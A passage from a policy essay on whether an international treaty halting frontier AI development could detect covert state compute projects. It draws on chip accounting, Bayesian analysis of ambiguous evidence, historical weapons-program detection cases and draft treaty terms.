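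Finding new algorithms takes computing power too. Epoch AI notes that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have achieved little, so researchers had to build larger models to learn that the method worked. Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Much of that spending goes to serving customers, but its growth suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect to need fewer chips.

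*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, so one that can do AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress without any more large training runs. Running models is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

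It is unclear which effect is stronger. Epoch AI's essay leans toward the view that a shortage of computing would hold automated research back, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year. Such a gain would shrink the project in the example from 100,000 H100-equivalents to one.

### Restricting research to keep projects large

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to ban research that makes general AI more capable, along with research that would undermine verification. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if the compute needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling threefold a year, so will the size of the clusters that inspectors have to monitor, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. The ban would still allow research on specialized AI such as self-driving cars. Barnett thinks governments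 would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The time gained would depend on how much the ban slowed algorithmic progress. After corresponding with the treaty's drafters, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, the project in the example would take 5.7 years to shrink to 10,000 H100-equivalents, instead of 2.1. Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last decades. To keep the project above 10,000 H100-equivalents for 20 years, the ban would have to hold progress below about 12% a year. Koopmanschap and Barten say future research should measure the effect of such bans.

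The ban is meant to keep projects visible, but the research itself can be hard to detect, since many useful innovations took only a handful of chips to develop. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people more than buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes regular interviews feasible. Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing.

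However, researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate. States may also refuse inspectors access to classified programs, and Barnett notes that this is a problem even if those programs do no AI research, because other states can't confirm it. The treaty would let members do medium-sized training runs only with approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence of banned research. Inspectors would get this evidence only if the state used the new method in a run they could see.

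Automated research would weaken the ban further, because interviews and employment records don't reveal research done by AI. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI systems can do this research, which gets harder as the leading companies automate more of their research.

A successful ban would also make it harder for inspectors to know how large a project to look for. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from the models that companies release, and under a halt there would be few new ones to study. If a state secretly found a much more efficient method, inspectors could keep searching for buildings several times larger than the state needed.

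## How reliable are judgments drawn from ambiguous signs of a secret program?

As a covert project gets smaller, more innocent buildings resemble it, and a government has to rely more on signs that have other explanations. How much it can conclude from such signs depends partly on how rare covert projects are.

Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings that could hold a covert project, and two of them do. Analysts examine satellite images of all 5,000, using a method that catches 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

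Covert sites flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

Innocent sites flagged: 4,998 × 0.02 ≈ 100

Chance that a flagged site is covert: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 100) ≈ 1.8%

About 98% of the buildings the method flags are innocent, even though it wrongly flags only about 2% of innocent buildings. The country has 2,499 innocent buildings for every covert one, so even a small error rate produces far more false positives than real finds.

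The analysts could then check the flagged buildings against electricity records, and those still flagged against records of chip shipments. The table assumes that these checks have the same error rates as the images and that their errors are independent.

| Evidence against a building | Covert sites still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
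| Images | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Images and electricity records | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| Images, electricity and shipping records | 1.5 | 0.04 | 97% |

Each flag multiplies the odds that a building is covert by 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often a sign appears at covert sites divided by how often it appears at innocent ones.

Requiring all three flags can miss covert sites. Each site has only a 73% chance of setting off all three, so there is a 47% chance that at least one of the two sites is missed. The analysts also don't know in advance that there are two. Even if the country had no covert project, about two innocent buildings would fail both the image and electricity checks.

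### When three signs are really one

The 97% figure depends on the checks' errors being unrelated. If an innocent building wrongly flagged by one check had a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged by each of the others, about 25 innocent buildings would get all three flags. A building with three flags would then have a 5.5% chance of being covert.

In practice, different checks often share a cause of error, as with the refrigerated warehouses that look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. Several agencies may also be repeating claims from the same informant. And an analyst who knows that a colleague has flagged a building may be more likely to treat an ambiguous shipping record as suspicious.

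Checks can also miss the same sites. A state careful enough to hide a building's purpose from satellites is probably careful about its paperwork, so three checks may catch fewer covert sites than calculated.

### What governments saw, missed and imagined

Nuclear and biological weapons programs provide most of the historical evidence about how well governments read such signs.

| Program | Work began | When outsiders understood it | What exposed it |
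|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | About 1973 | 1989 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector and postwar inspections |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile group's announcement and satellite images |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | By 2007 | 2009 | Years of Western intelligence work |
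| Iraqi weapons stockpiles, 2003 | They didn't exist | 2003 to 2004 | A search after the invasion |

The table includes only programs that eventually came to light, so the typical delay for all secret programs could be longer.

Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret facilities after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared parts of the Tuwaitha research center about twice a year, while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work elsewhere at the site. When the American-led air campaign began in January 1991, its target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors found more than 20 after the war.

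American satellites had photographed one of the most important sites, a large plant at Tarmiya, but analysts hadn't recognized it. They expected centrifuges, and Iraq was enriching uranium there with calutrons, bulky electromagnetic machines that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Anyone who identifies AI data centers by their resemblance to known ones could likewise miss one with an unfamiliar design.

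Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that the safeguards system largely missed Iraq's nuclear program. That failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. They find that detection tools have tended to improve in jumps after such crises. If the first failure is the one that matters for AI, improvements made afterward would come too late.

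### How long a large organization kept a secret

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the program the treaty forbade. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

One sign of the program came in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk. American intelligence correctly suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the program's real scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

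Biopreparat and its partners employed tens of thousands of people. If 3,000 of them knew what the work was for, they kept the secret for about 45,000 person-years before a decisive defection. The earlier model of human sources assumed that each person had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the program each year. One case can't establish a rate, but this one suggests that even the lower value may be too high for a closed state.

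During the same period the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxic weapons to its allies in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a poisonous "yellow rain." Scientists who examined samples of the yellow spots found mostly bee droppings. The United States had underestimated a huge biological program, and it had also reported an attack that probably didn't happen. It never withdrew the accusation.

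### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, a US-led search found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its banned weapons in 1991 but hadn't kept good enough records to prove it.

The case for the weapons seemed to rest on many separate signs. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that several of them were much weaker than they looked:

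- Almost 100 intelligence reports about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. Germany's intelligence service had him in its care, and American analysts relied on him without questioning him themselves.
- Analysts thought that activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased. In fact, the United States had started photographing the sites more often.
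- Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department thought they were for ordinary rockets, and were right.

The mistake about the photographs could easily recur with AI. A government that watched a rival's industrial parks more closely would see more new chillers and substations, even if construction hadn't sped up.

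Past experience made the error more likely. The same agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and Iraq had lied to inspectors for years afterwards. It was reasonable to start out thinking that Iraq was likely hiding something, but this also made weak evidence look convincing.

UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before the invasion in March. They found no stockpiles, and the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. How far should this have changed anyone's mind? Suppose a government was 90% sure that the weapons existed, and that the inspections had a 70% chance of finding them. The probability after an unsuccessful search is:

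0.90 × 0.30 ÷ (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10) ≈ 73%

One could still reasonably think Iraq probably had weapons, but with much less confidence. If the inspections had a 90% chance of finding any weapons that existed, finding none would lower the probability that Iraq had them to 47%. American officials instead often treated the lack of discoveries as evidence of good concealment.

### Three sites discovered before they were ready

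In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors got in the following February. Construction was well advanced, but the warning time was still long, because Iran did not enrich uranium there on a significant scale until several years later, partly because it suspended work during negotiations. The undeclared plant was suspicious but not a clear violation, since the safeguards rules Iran then followed required it to provide design information only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

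Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, took longer to understand. American officials later said they had followed the site for several years. Because a tunnel can have many uses, they became confident of its purpose only in 2009. The United States, Britain and France announced the discovery that September, four days after Iran told the IAEA about the plant. Iran began enriching there around the end of 2011, so detection again came early enough for diplomacy.

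American analysts had noticed a large, puzzling building in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates but hadn't identified it as a reactor. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave them photographs taken inside. US officials later said they had high confidence that the building held a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Israel nonetheless bombed the building that September. The IAEA didn't conclude until 2011 that it was "very likely" a reactor.

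The photographs were much better evidence of what the building was than of what Syria planned to do. Monitors of nuclear programs can partly avoid the question of intent by watching uranium and plutonium. Allison and Herzog note that a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory, but producing the material usually requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to these materials, but they have many more innocent uses than highly enriched uranium. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed, while no comparable advance greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

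### What inspectors know about Iran now

Before June 2025, inspectors in Iran could measure its uranium precisely. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA's latest estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% as of 13 June 2025. The IAEA considers about 42 kg of this enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Yet the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

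Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June, and the United States joined in. Inspectors haven't returned to the bombed sites since. EconoTimes reports that the IAEA can't establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

Iran also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had not seen it as of November. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that they don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the most recent quarter, the only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

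The uranium could be under rubble, or Iran could have moved some of it. Satellite images might show trucks or digging, but they can't show how enriched a container's contents are.

Iranian nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The strikes left outsiders knowing less about the uranium Iran already had, whatever their effect on its ability to enrich more.

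### Three inspections or seven

No monitoring system removes all doubt, so governments must decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a dispute in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States was asking for seven.

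An example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, inspectors choose which to visit at random, and a visit always exposes a test if there was one. If only one of the 50 was a test, inspectors would have a 6% chance of catching it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If ten were tests, they would have a 50% chance of catching at least one with three visits and an 81% chance with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

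Seven visits are clearly better than three, but whether either is enough depends on how much a state could gain from one secret test or from ten, and on how much it would fear a 50% chance of exposure. The figures of seven and three were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also still disagreed on other matters, including how the inspections would work, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

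Some of the technical arguments were also political. Drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, Daley describes a dispute over whether a state could muffle underground explosions. Muffling was possible, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that favored the cheater, while supporters emphasized the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

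Daley expects the same fight over any limit on training compute. Some objections will identify real defects, while others will come from people who oppose any agreement but present their opposition as concern about defects. Asking for more monitoring to settle the dispute can deepen it, because inspectors with more access can also learn more secrets. The inspected state then shares less, which raises more doubt and leads the doubters to ask for still more access.

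Joint testing might slow this cycle. Before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ways to monitor such a ban. Daley thinks this is a useful model for AI but much too slow. Joint tests for AI would need to measure how often monitoring equipment misses violations, how often it raises false alarms, and what confidential information it leaks.

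### The case against demanding certainty

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) urges people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. The worse a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about the worst case. American planners, for example, never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Uncertainty about a rival can then lead to harmful reactions.

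One example is the "missile gap," the feared Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. Three months later, after more satellite photographs came in, it lowered the estimate to 10 to 25. The photographs made a Soviet lead very unlikely, though they didn't prove that no other missiles existed.

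A government that rejects monitoring with an 80% chance of catching a violation usually has to rely on its own satellites and spies, which may do worse. The 20% chance of missing a violation is therefore an argument against an agreement only if the agreement would leave the government worse off than having none. This could happen if the government honors the limit while a rival secretly goes ahead.

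The nuclear comparison may make this tradeoff look easier than it is for AI. A superpower with thousands of warheads gains little from hiding a few more. Daley points out that some arms control agreements relied partly on this kind of balance, while an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. An 80% chance of catching a hidden project would be alarmingly low if that project could decide the outcome, but it might be good enough if a lead in AI turned out to be temporary. People who disagree about whether AI agreements are verifiable may really be disagreeing about whether a lead would last.

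### Detecting violations that matter, in time

Arms control negotiators use a standard between perfect detection and trust. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater the benefit of the violation. Earlier administrations had called much the same standard "adequate" verification. Under this standard, inspectors can miss small violations as long as these don't add up to a militarily significant one.

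Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's core task as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might take. For material that a state could quickly put into a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month. In Iran, it has now been unable to check about ten bombs' worth of material for well over a year.

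Timing can change the result a lot. Take the project from the earlier example, which needs 27 months to build its data center and train a model. If monitors have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, the chance that they find it before training ends is:

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

But if governments need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, only discoveries in the first 15 months are useful:

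1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

If the state uses an existing data center instead, the project takes 100 days and monitors never discover it early enough. Faster government responses would then help more than better detection. Daley therefore wants rapid inspections of suspicious sites, with penalties agreed in advance. He argues that finding out about a training run after someone has copied the finished model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

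AI has no accepted equivalent of a significant quantity. A FLOP limit can stand in for one, but the amount of computing that matters will probably keep falling. What counts as adequate for a halt treaty also depends on what its members could still do after a breach.

### Beijing Military City

An accusation that a country is running a secret AI project might begin with something like the construction site southwest of Beijing that the Financial Times reported on in January 2025. According to a summary of the story by Babel, a Ukrainian news site, satellite images show about 1,500 acres of construction, and the main work began in mid-2024. US intelligence calls the project Beijing Military City. Military analysts suspect it will contain bunkers to protect China's top military leaders in a war.

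AsiaNews (2025) describes guards who turn people away and signs that forbid photography and drones. It adds that Chinese websites contain no official mention of the project, which would be odd for a commercial development.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the site might also hide a huge data center. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Webster argues that the complex has plenty of space, an excuse for heavy security, signs of underground construction and a nearby lake that could supply cooling. He also says that his preliminary review, which he calls non-specialist, found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

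These signs are about as likely without a frontier AI project as with one, because a wartime command center would also have guards, tunnels and a ban on photographs. Suppose that before hearing about them, someone thought there was a 1% chance that a Chinese military complex of this size contained such a project. If the signs were equally likely either way, the chance would still be 1%. If they were twice as likely with a project, it would rise only to about 2%.

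Webster also makes a misleading comparison when he calls the site far bigger than Meta's planned 92-acre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The 92 acres roughly match the 4 million square feet of floor space that Meta announced for its buildings. The announced land covers 2,250 acres, more than the whole Beijing site. The site near Beijing clearly has room for a data center, but so do many other places.

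The starting estimate depends partly on what China's government wants. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. Many other experts think China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy. The government's August 2025 plan sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no goal of building the most capable model. If Johnson is right, a covert project somewhere in China is more likely, but that is only weak evidence that this particular site houses one.

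Webster adds that China would try to hide evidence of a covert program. That is probably true, so finding nothing is only weak evidence against the claim, but it can't count in the claim's favor. If a competent search had an 80% chance of spotting a large AI site's cooling equipment or power supply, finding neither would reduce a 1% probability to about 0.2%. Webster's review would justify a smaller reduction because it was quick and some of the equipment may not be there yet.

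The site's electricity supply would probably be the most useful thing to check. If the power lines and on-site generators could deliver only 30 MW, the complex couldn't run a 100 MW cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, whatever was underground. Offices and bunkers would be unlikely to need several hundred megawatts, so a connection that large would justify a much closer look.

Other evidence could confirm the suspicion more directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among the sources a government can use without the other side's permission. Records of tens of thousands of AI chips going to the site would be strong evidence, especially if an engineer who had worked there independently described the same machines. Chips made in China wouldn't appear in customs records, so finding no record of shipments would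 prove little.

An inspection could settle the matter, but China is very unlikely to let foreigners into a bunker built to protect its leaders in a nuclear war. It would have the same reason to refuse whether or not the bunker held a data center.

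## What happens to a halt treaty if a secret project goes undetected?

A halt treaty can survive some undetected cheating. How much depends mostly on how many chips its members fail to find at the start and how quickly someone could build dangerous AI with those chips. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains enough numbers and deadlines to estimate how much cheating it could tolerate.

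### What members would have to do

The draft is meant to prevent *superintelligence*, which it defines as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Nobody can test for superintelligence in advance, so the rules limit computing instead.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
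| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one place or one network | 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The limit for existing models is stricter because many are already very capable. Scher and colleagues say that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall the copies people have downloaded, but it can try to stop people from making these models much more capable.

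A developer planning a medium-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so each country could block the other's medium-sized projects. The two countries would also form the first Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. In an emergency, its director could immediately change a limit for up to 30 days.

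Each member would have 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until they were destroyed under supervision.

If a member exceeded the training limits without permission, the others would assume it was trying to build superintelligence. They wouldn't have to prove intent before imposing sanctions or, if those failed, disrupting the project.

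The draft lets a member keep 16 H100s unmonitored, which is enough to break the limit for existing models. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about ten days and 10²⁴ in almost three years, which is slow enough to protect the ban on new models. But they would pass the 10²³ limit for existing models in about 104 days.

### What the draft assumes about detection

Scher and colleagues devote an appendix to ways of locating existing chips, and they discuss most of the assumptions behind the search openly. The plan needs all of these to be true:

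- Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips.
- Intelligence agencies and police can find nearly all the chips that already exist.
- Nobody can make new AI chips in secret.
- No state already has a large secret AI facility.
- Inspectors can physically reach the chips, because checks over the internet are immature and owners could get around them.
- Members will act on what they learn.

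The assumption about making new chips is the safest, because so few factories can do it. The assumption about existing chips is the weakest, because public chip accounting leaves roughly a million H100-equivalents unexplained. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably didn't exist when they wrote, but they expect this could change as governments realize how much AI matters. They also say it is hard to predict how well their measures would work. The two main threats they name to the treaty are secret projects backed by member states and countries that never join.

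### Limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in three other proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, but also require licenses for smaller runs and cap processing speed. The last column of the table uses the earlier H100 assumptions.

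| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval or license needed above | Cap on processing speed | H100-equivalents that reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | About 170 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None | About 1,700 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | About 170,000 |
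| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | About 170,000 |

The proposals with the loosest training limits are harder to enforce than they look. If the speed cap proposed by Miotti and colleagues applies to each cluster, inspectors have to find any cluster above 5,000 to 10,000 H100s, depending on which arithmetic precision the cap counts. That is close to the size at which satellites stop detecting clusters reliably. A cluster at the cap would take about nine years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilization, so the speed cap determines how small a hidden cluster inspectors have to worry about.

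A higher limit also leaves less room for error. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is only twice the training compute of Grok 4, and the largest runs today have probably passed it. If AI becomes dangerous near the limit, a cheater who exceeds it slightly may already have a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. But their inspectors then have to look for clusters a thousand times smaller.

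### The first 120 days

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow after the treaty starts, so members need to search for hidden chips only at the start. The start is therefore the treaty's hardest stage, because members have to find millions of chips that companies bought and moved when nobody was required to track them.

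They would also have to do it quickly. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow are longer than the 100-day training run in the earlier example, and in that time 100,000 H100s could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 700 times the limit. The ban on such training would already be in force, but inspectors wouldn't yet know where all the chips were. Governments would also know months or years ahead that a treaty was coming, so a state that planned to cheat could start setting chips aside before it signed.

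Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, whatever their share of the world's total. They are responding to the objection that old chips don't matter much because new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. Their argument holds under a halt treaty, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can train the same model whether it is 1% of the world's chips or 0.01%, and the treaty allows nobody to stay ahead of it.

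Members also can't rely on each other's declarations. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Smuggled chips make this worse, because China's government may know where they are, but the United States has no reliable sales records to check a Chinese declaration against.

Syria shows what an incomplete declaration can lead to. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. In 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in late 2024, the convention's inspectors said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the program,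 compared with the 27 Syria had declared.

Hidden AI chips would wear out. If 10% of the working chips failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, a state that hid 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about 265,000 left after six years. That is still more than twice what the frontier project in the earlier example used.

### How long a hidden project would take

Suppose dangerous AI is *D* years away at the pace the leading companies would keep without a treaty. A covert project has fewer chips and people, so it moves at a fraction *f* of that pace and needs *D* ÷ *f* years.

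If *D* is 3, a project moving at a tenth of the normal pace needs 30 years, and one at half the pace needs 6. If other countries also have a 30% chance of discovering it each year, the chance that it stays hidden for 6 years is:

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Pace (*f*) | Years needed | Stays hidden, 30% yearly chance of discovery | Stays hidden, 10% | Stays hidden, 5% |
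|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.4% | 28% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12% | 53% | 74% |
| 1 | 3 | 34% | 73% | 86% |

Slowing a project down helps twice, because it delays the danger and gives other countries more years in which to find it.

A 30% yearly chance of discovery is probably optimistic. The five weapons programs described earlier (one Soviet, one Iraqi, one Syrian and two Iranian) stayed hidden or misunderstood for about 35 years in total, or one discovery every seven years, which is about 14% a year. At that rate, a six-year project has a 40% chance of staying hidden. The 14% rate leaves out any programs that nobody ever discovered, so the true rate for weapons programs may be lower. But a treaty with chip tracking and inspectors would make an AI project easier to find than most of those programs were.

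The result also depends heavily on when the treaty starts. If dangerous AI is only one year away at that point, a secret project working at half the normal pace needs two years to build it. With a 30% chance of detection each year, the project's chance of staying hidden until it finishes rises from 12% to 49%. A treaty signed two years later would therefore need much better detection to be equally safe.

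I know of no way to work out from existing data how many chips correspond to a given *f*, but two rough assumptions about how pace depends on computing power give a range. For both, I assume that a project needs a million H100-equivalents, about the size of the largest known data center, to move at the normal pace. If pace is proportional to computing power, a hidden project with 100,000 moves at 0.1 of the normal pace. If pace falls only with the square root of computing power, because clever researchers can partly make up for missing chips, the project moves at about 0.32 of the normal pace and needs nine and a half years.

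Suppose the halt has to last 20 years and nobody finds the hidden project. With *D* at 3, the treaty survives only if *f* is below 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. That allows about 150,000 hidden H100-equivalents under the proportional assumption but only about 22,000 under the square-root one. If the world has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, members would need to find about 99.7% of them under the first assumption and 99.96% under the second.

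Public chip accounting falls far short of that. Satellites might find a single site of 150,000 H100-equivalents. They can mostly detect one of 22,000 if nobody is hiding it, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealed sites of that size can't be ruled out. So a long halt treaty probably can't rely only on finding enough chips at the start. It also needs a decent chance of discovering a secret project later. If the project ran at half the normal pace, keeping its chance of success below 5% would take a yearly discovery rate of about 39%.

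All of this treats *f* as constant, but it would change. Worn-out chips would slow the project, while better algorithms and AI that does its own research would speed it up. The speedup worries me more, because a hidden team could get faster each year while the inspectors' task got no easier.

### The hidden chips in "Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the most detailed public attempt to estimate these quantities in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies keep training better models in monitored data centers, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause, once AI is about as capable as the best human experts.

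A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) in a covert project without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States is equally competent at carrying out its side of the plan. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The scenario itself uses a smaller figure, around 500,000 out of 200 million worldwide in early 2029.

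In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of chips. A project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Since 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's range, this estimate is close to the group's pessimistic case.

The AI Futures Project expects that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal, so *D* is about one year. If the hidden project needs slightly more than ten years, then *f*, its speed relative to the normal pace, is just under a tenth. If *f* were a fifth, the project would need only five years and could finish before the planned pause. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very unsure.

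Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than a halt treaty because the lawful projects keep growing. A cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents is 0.25% of the world's total in 2029 and a smaller share each year after that. The plan also makes all AI research public, so a hidden project can copy new algorithms. The plan therefore gets most of its progress from additional chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

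The pause is the weak point, because a hidden project can catch up while the lawful ones stand still. In the scenario, better tools have made both governments confident by 2040 that nobody is hiding anything. These tools include ways to monitor AI without exposing secrets, and lie detectors more reliable than any that exist today.

### Accusations when nobody can be sure

A treaty can also break down when nobody has cheated. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. In 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. American analysts had estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves. Many seismologists thought the estimates were too high, because rock at the main Soviet test site carries the waves better than rock in Nevada. The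 two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

A FLOP limit could cause the same kind of dispute. The energy a single chip uses per operation can vary by a factor of two, so a permitted run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a forbidden one of 1.2 × 10²⁴ might use the same amount of electricity. Inspectors with access to the code could tell them apart, but a foreign government relying on its own sensors might not be able to.

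To settle suspicions, the draft relies mainly on challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it, so the accused state can't block it alone. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may have revealed a source.

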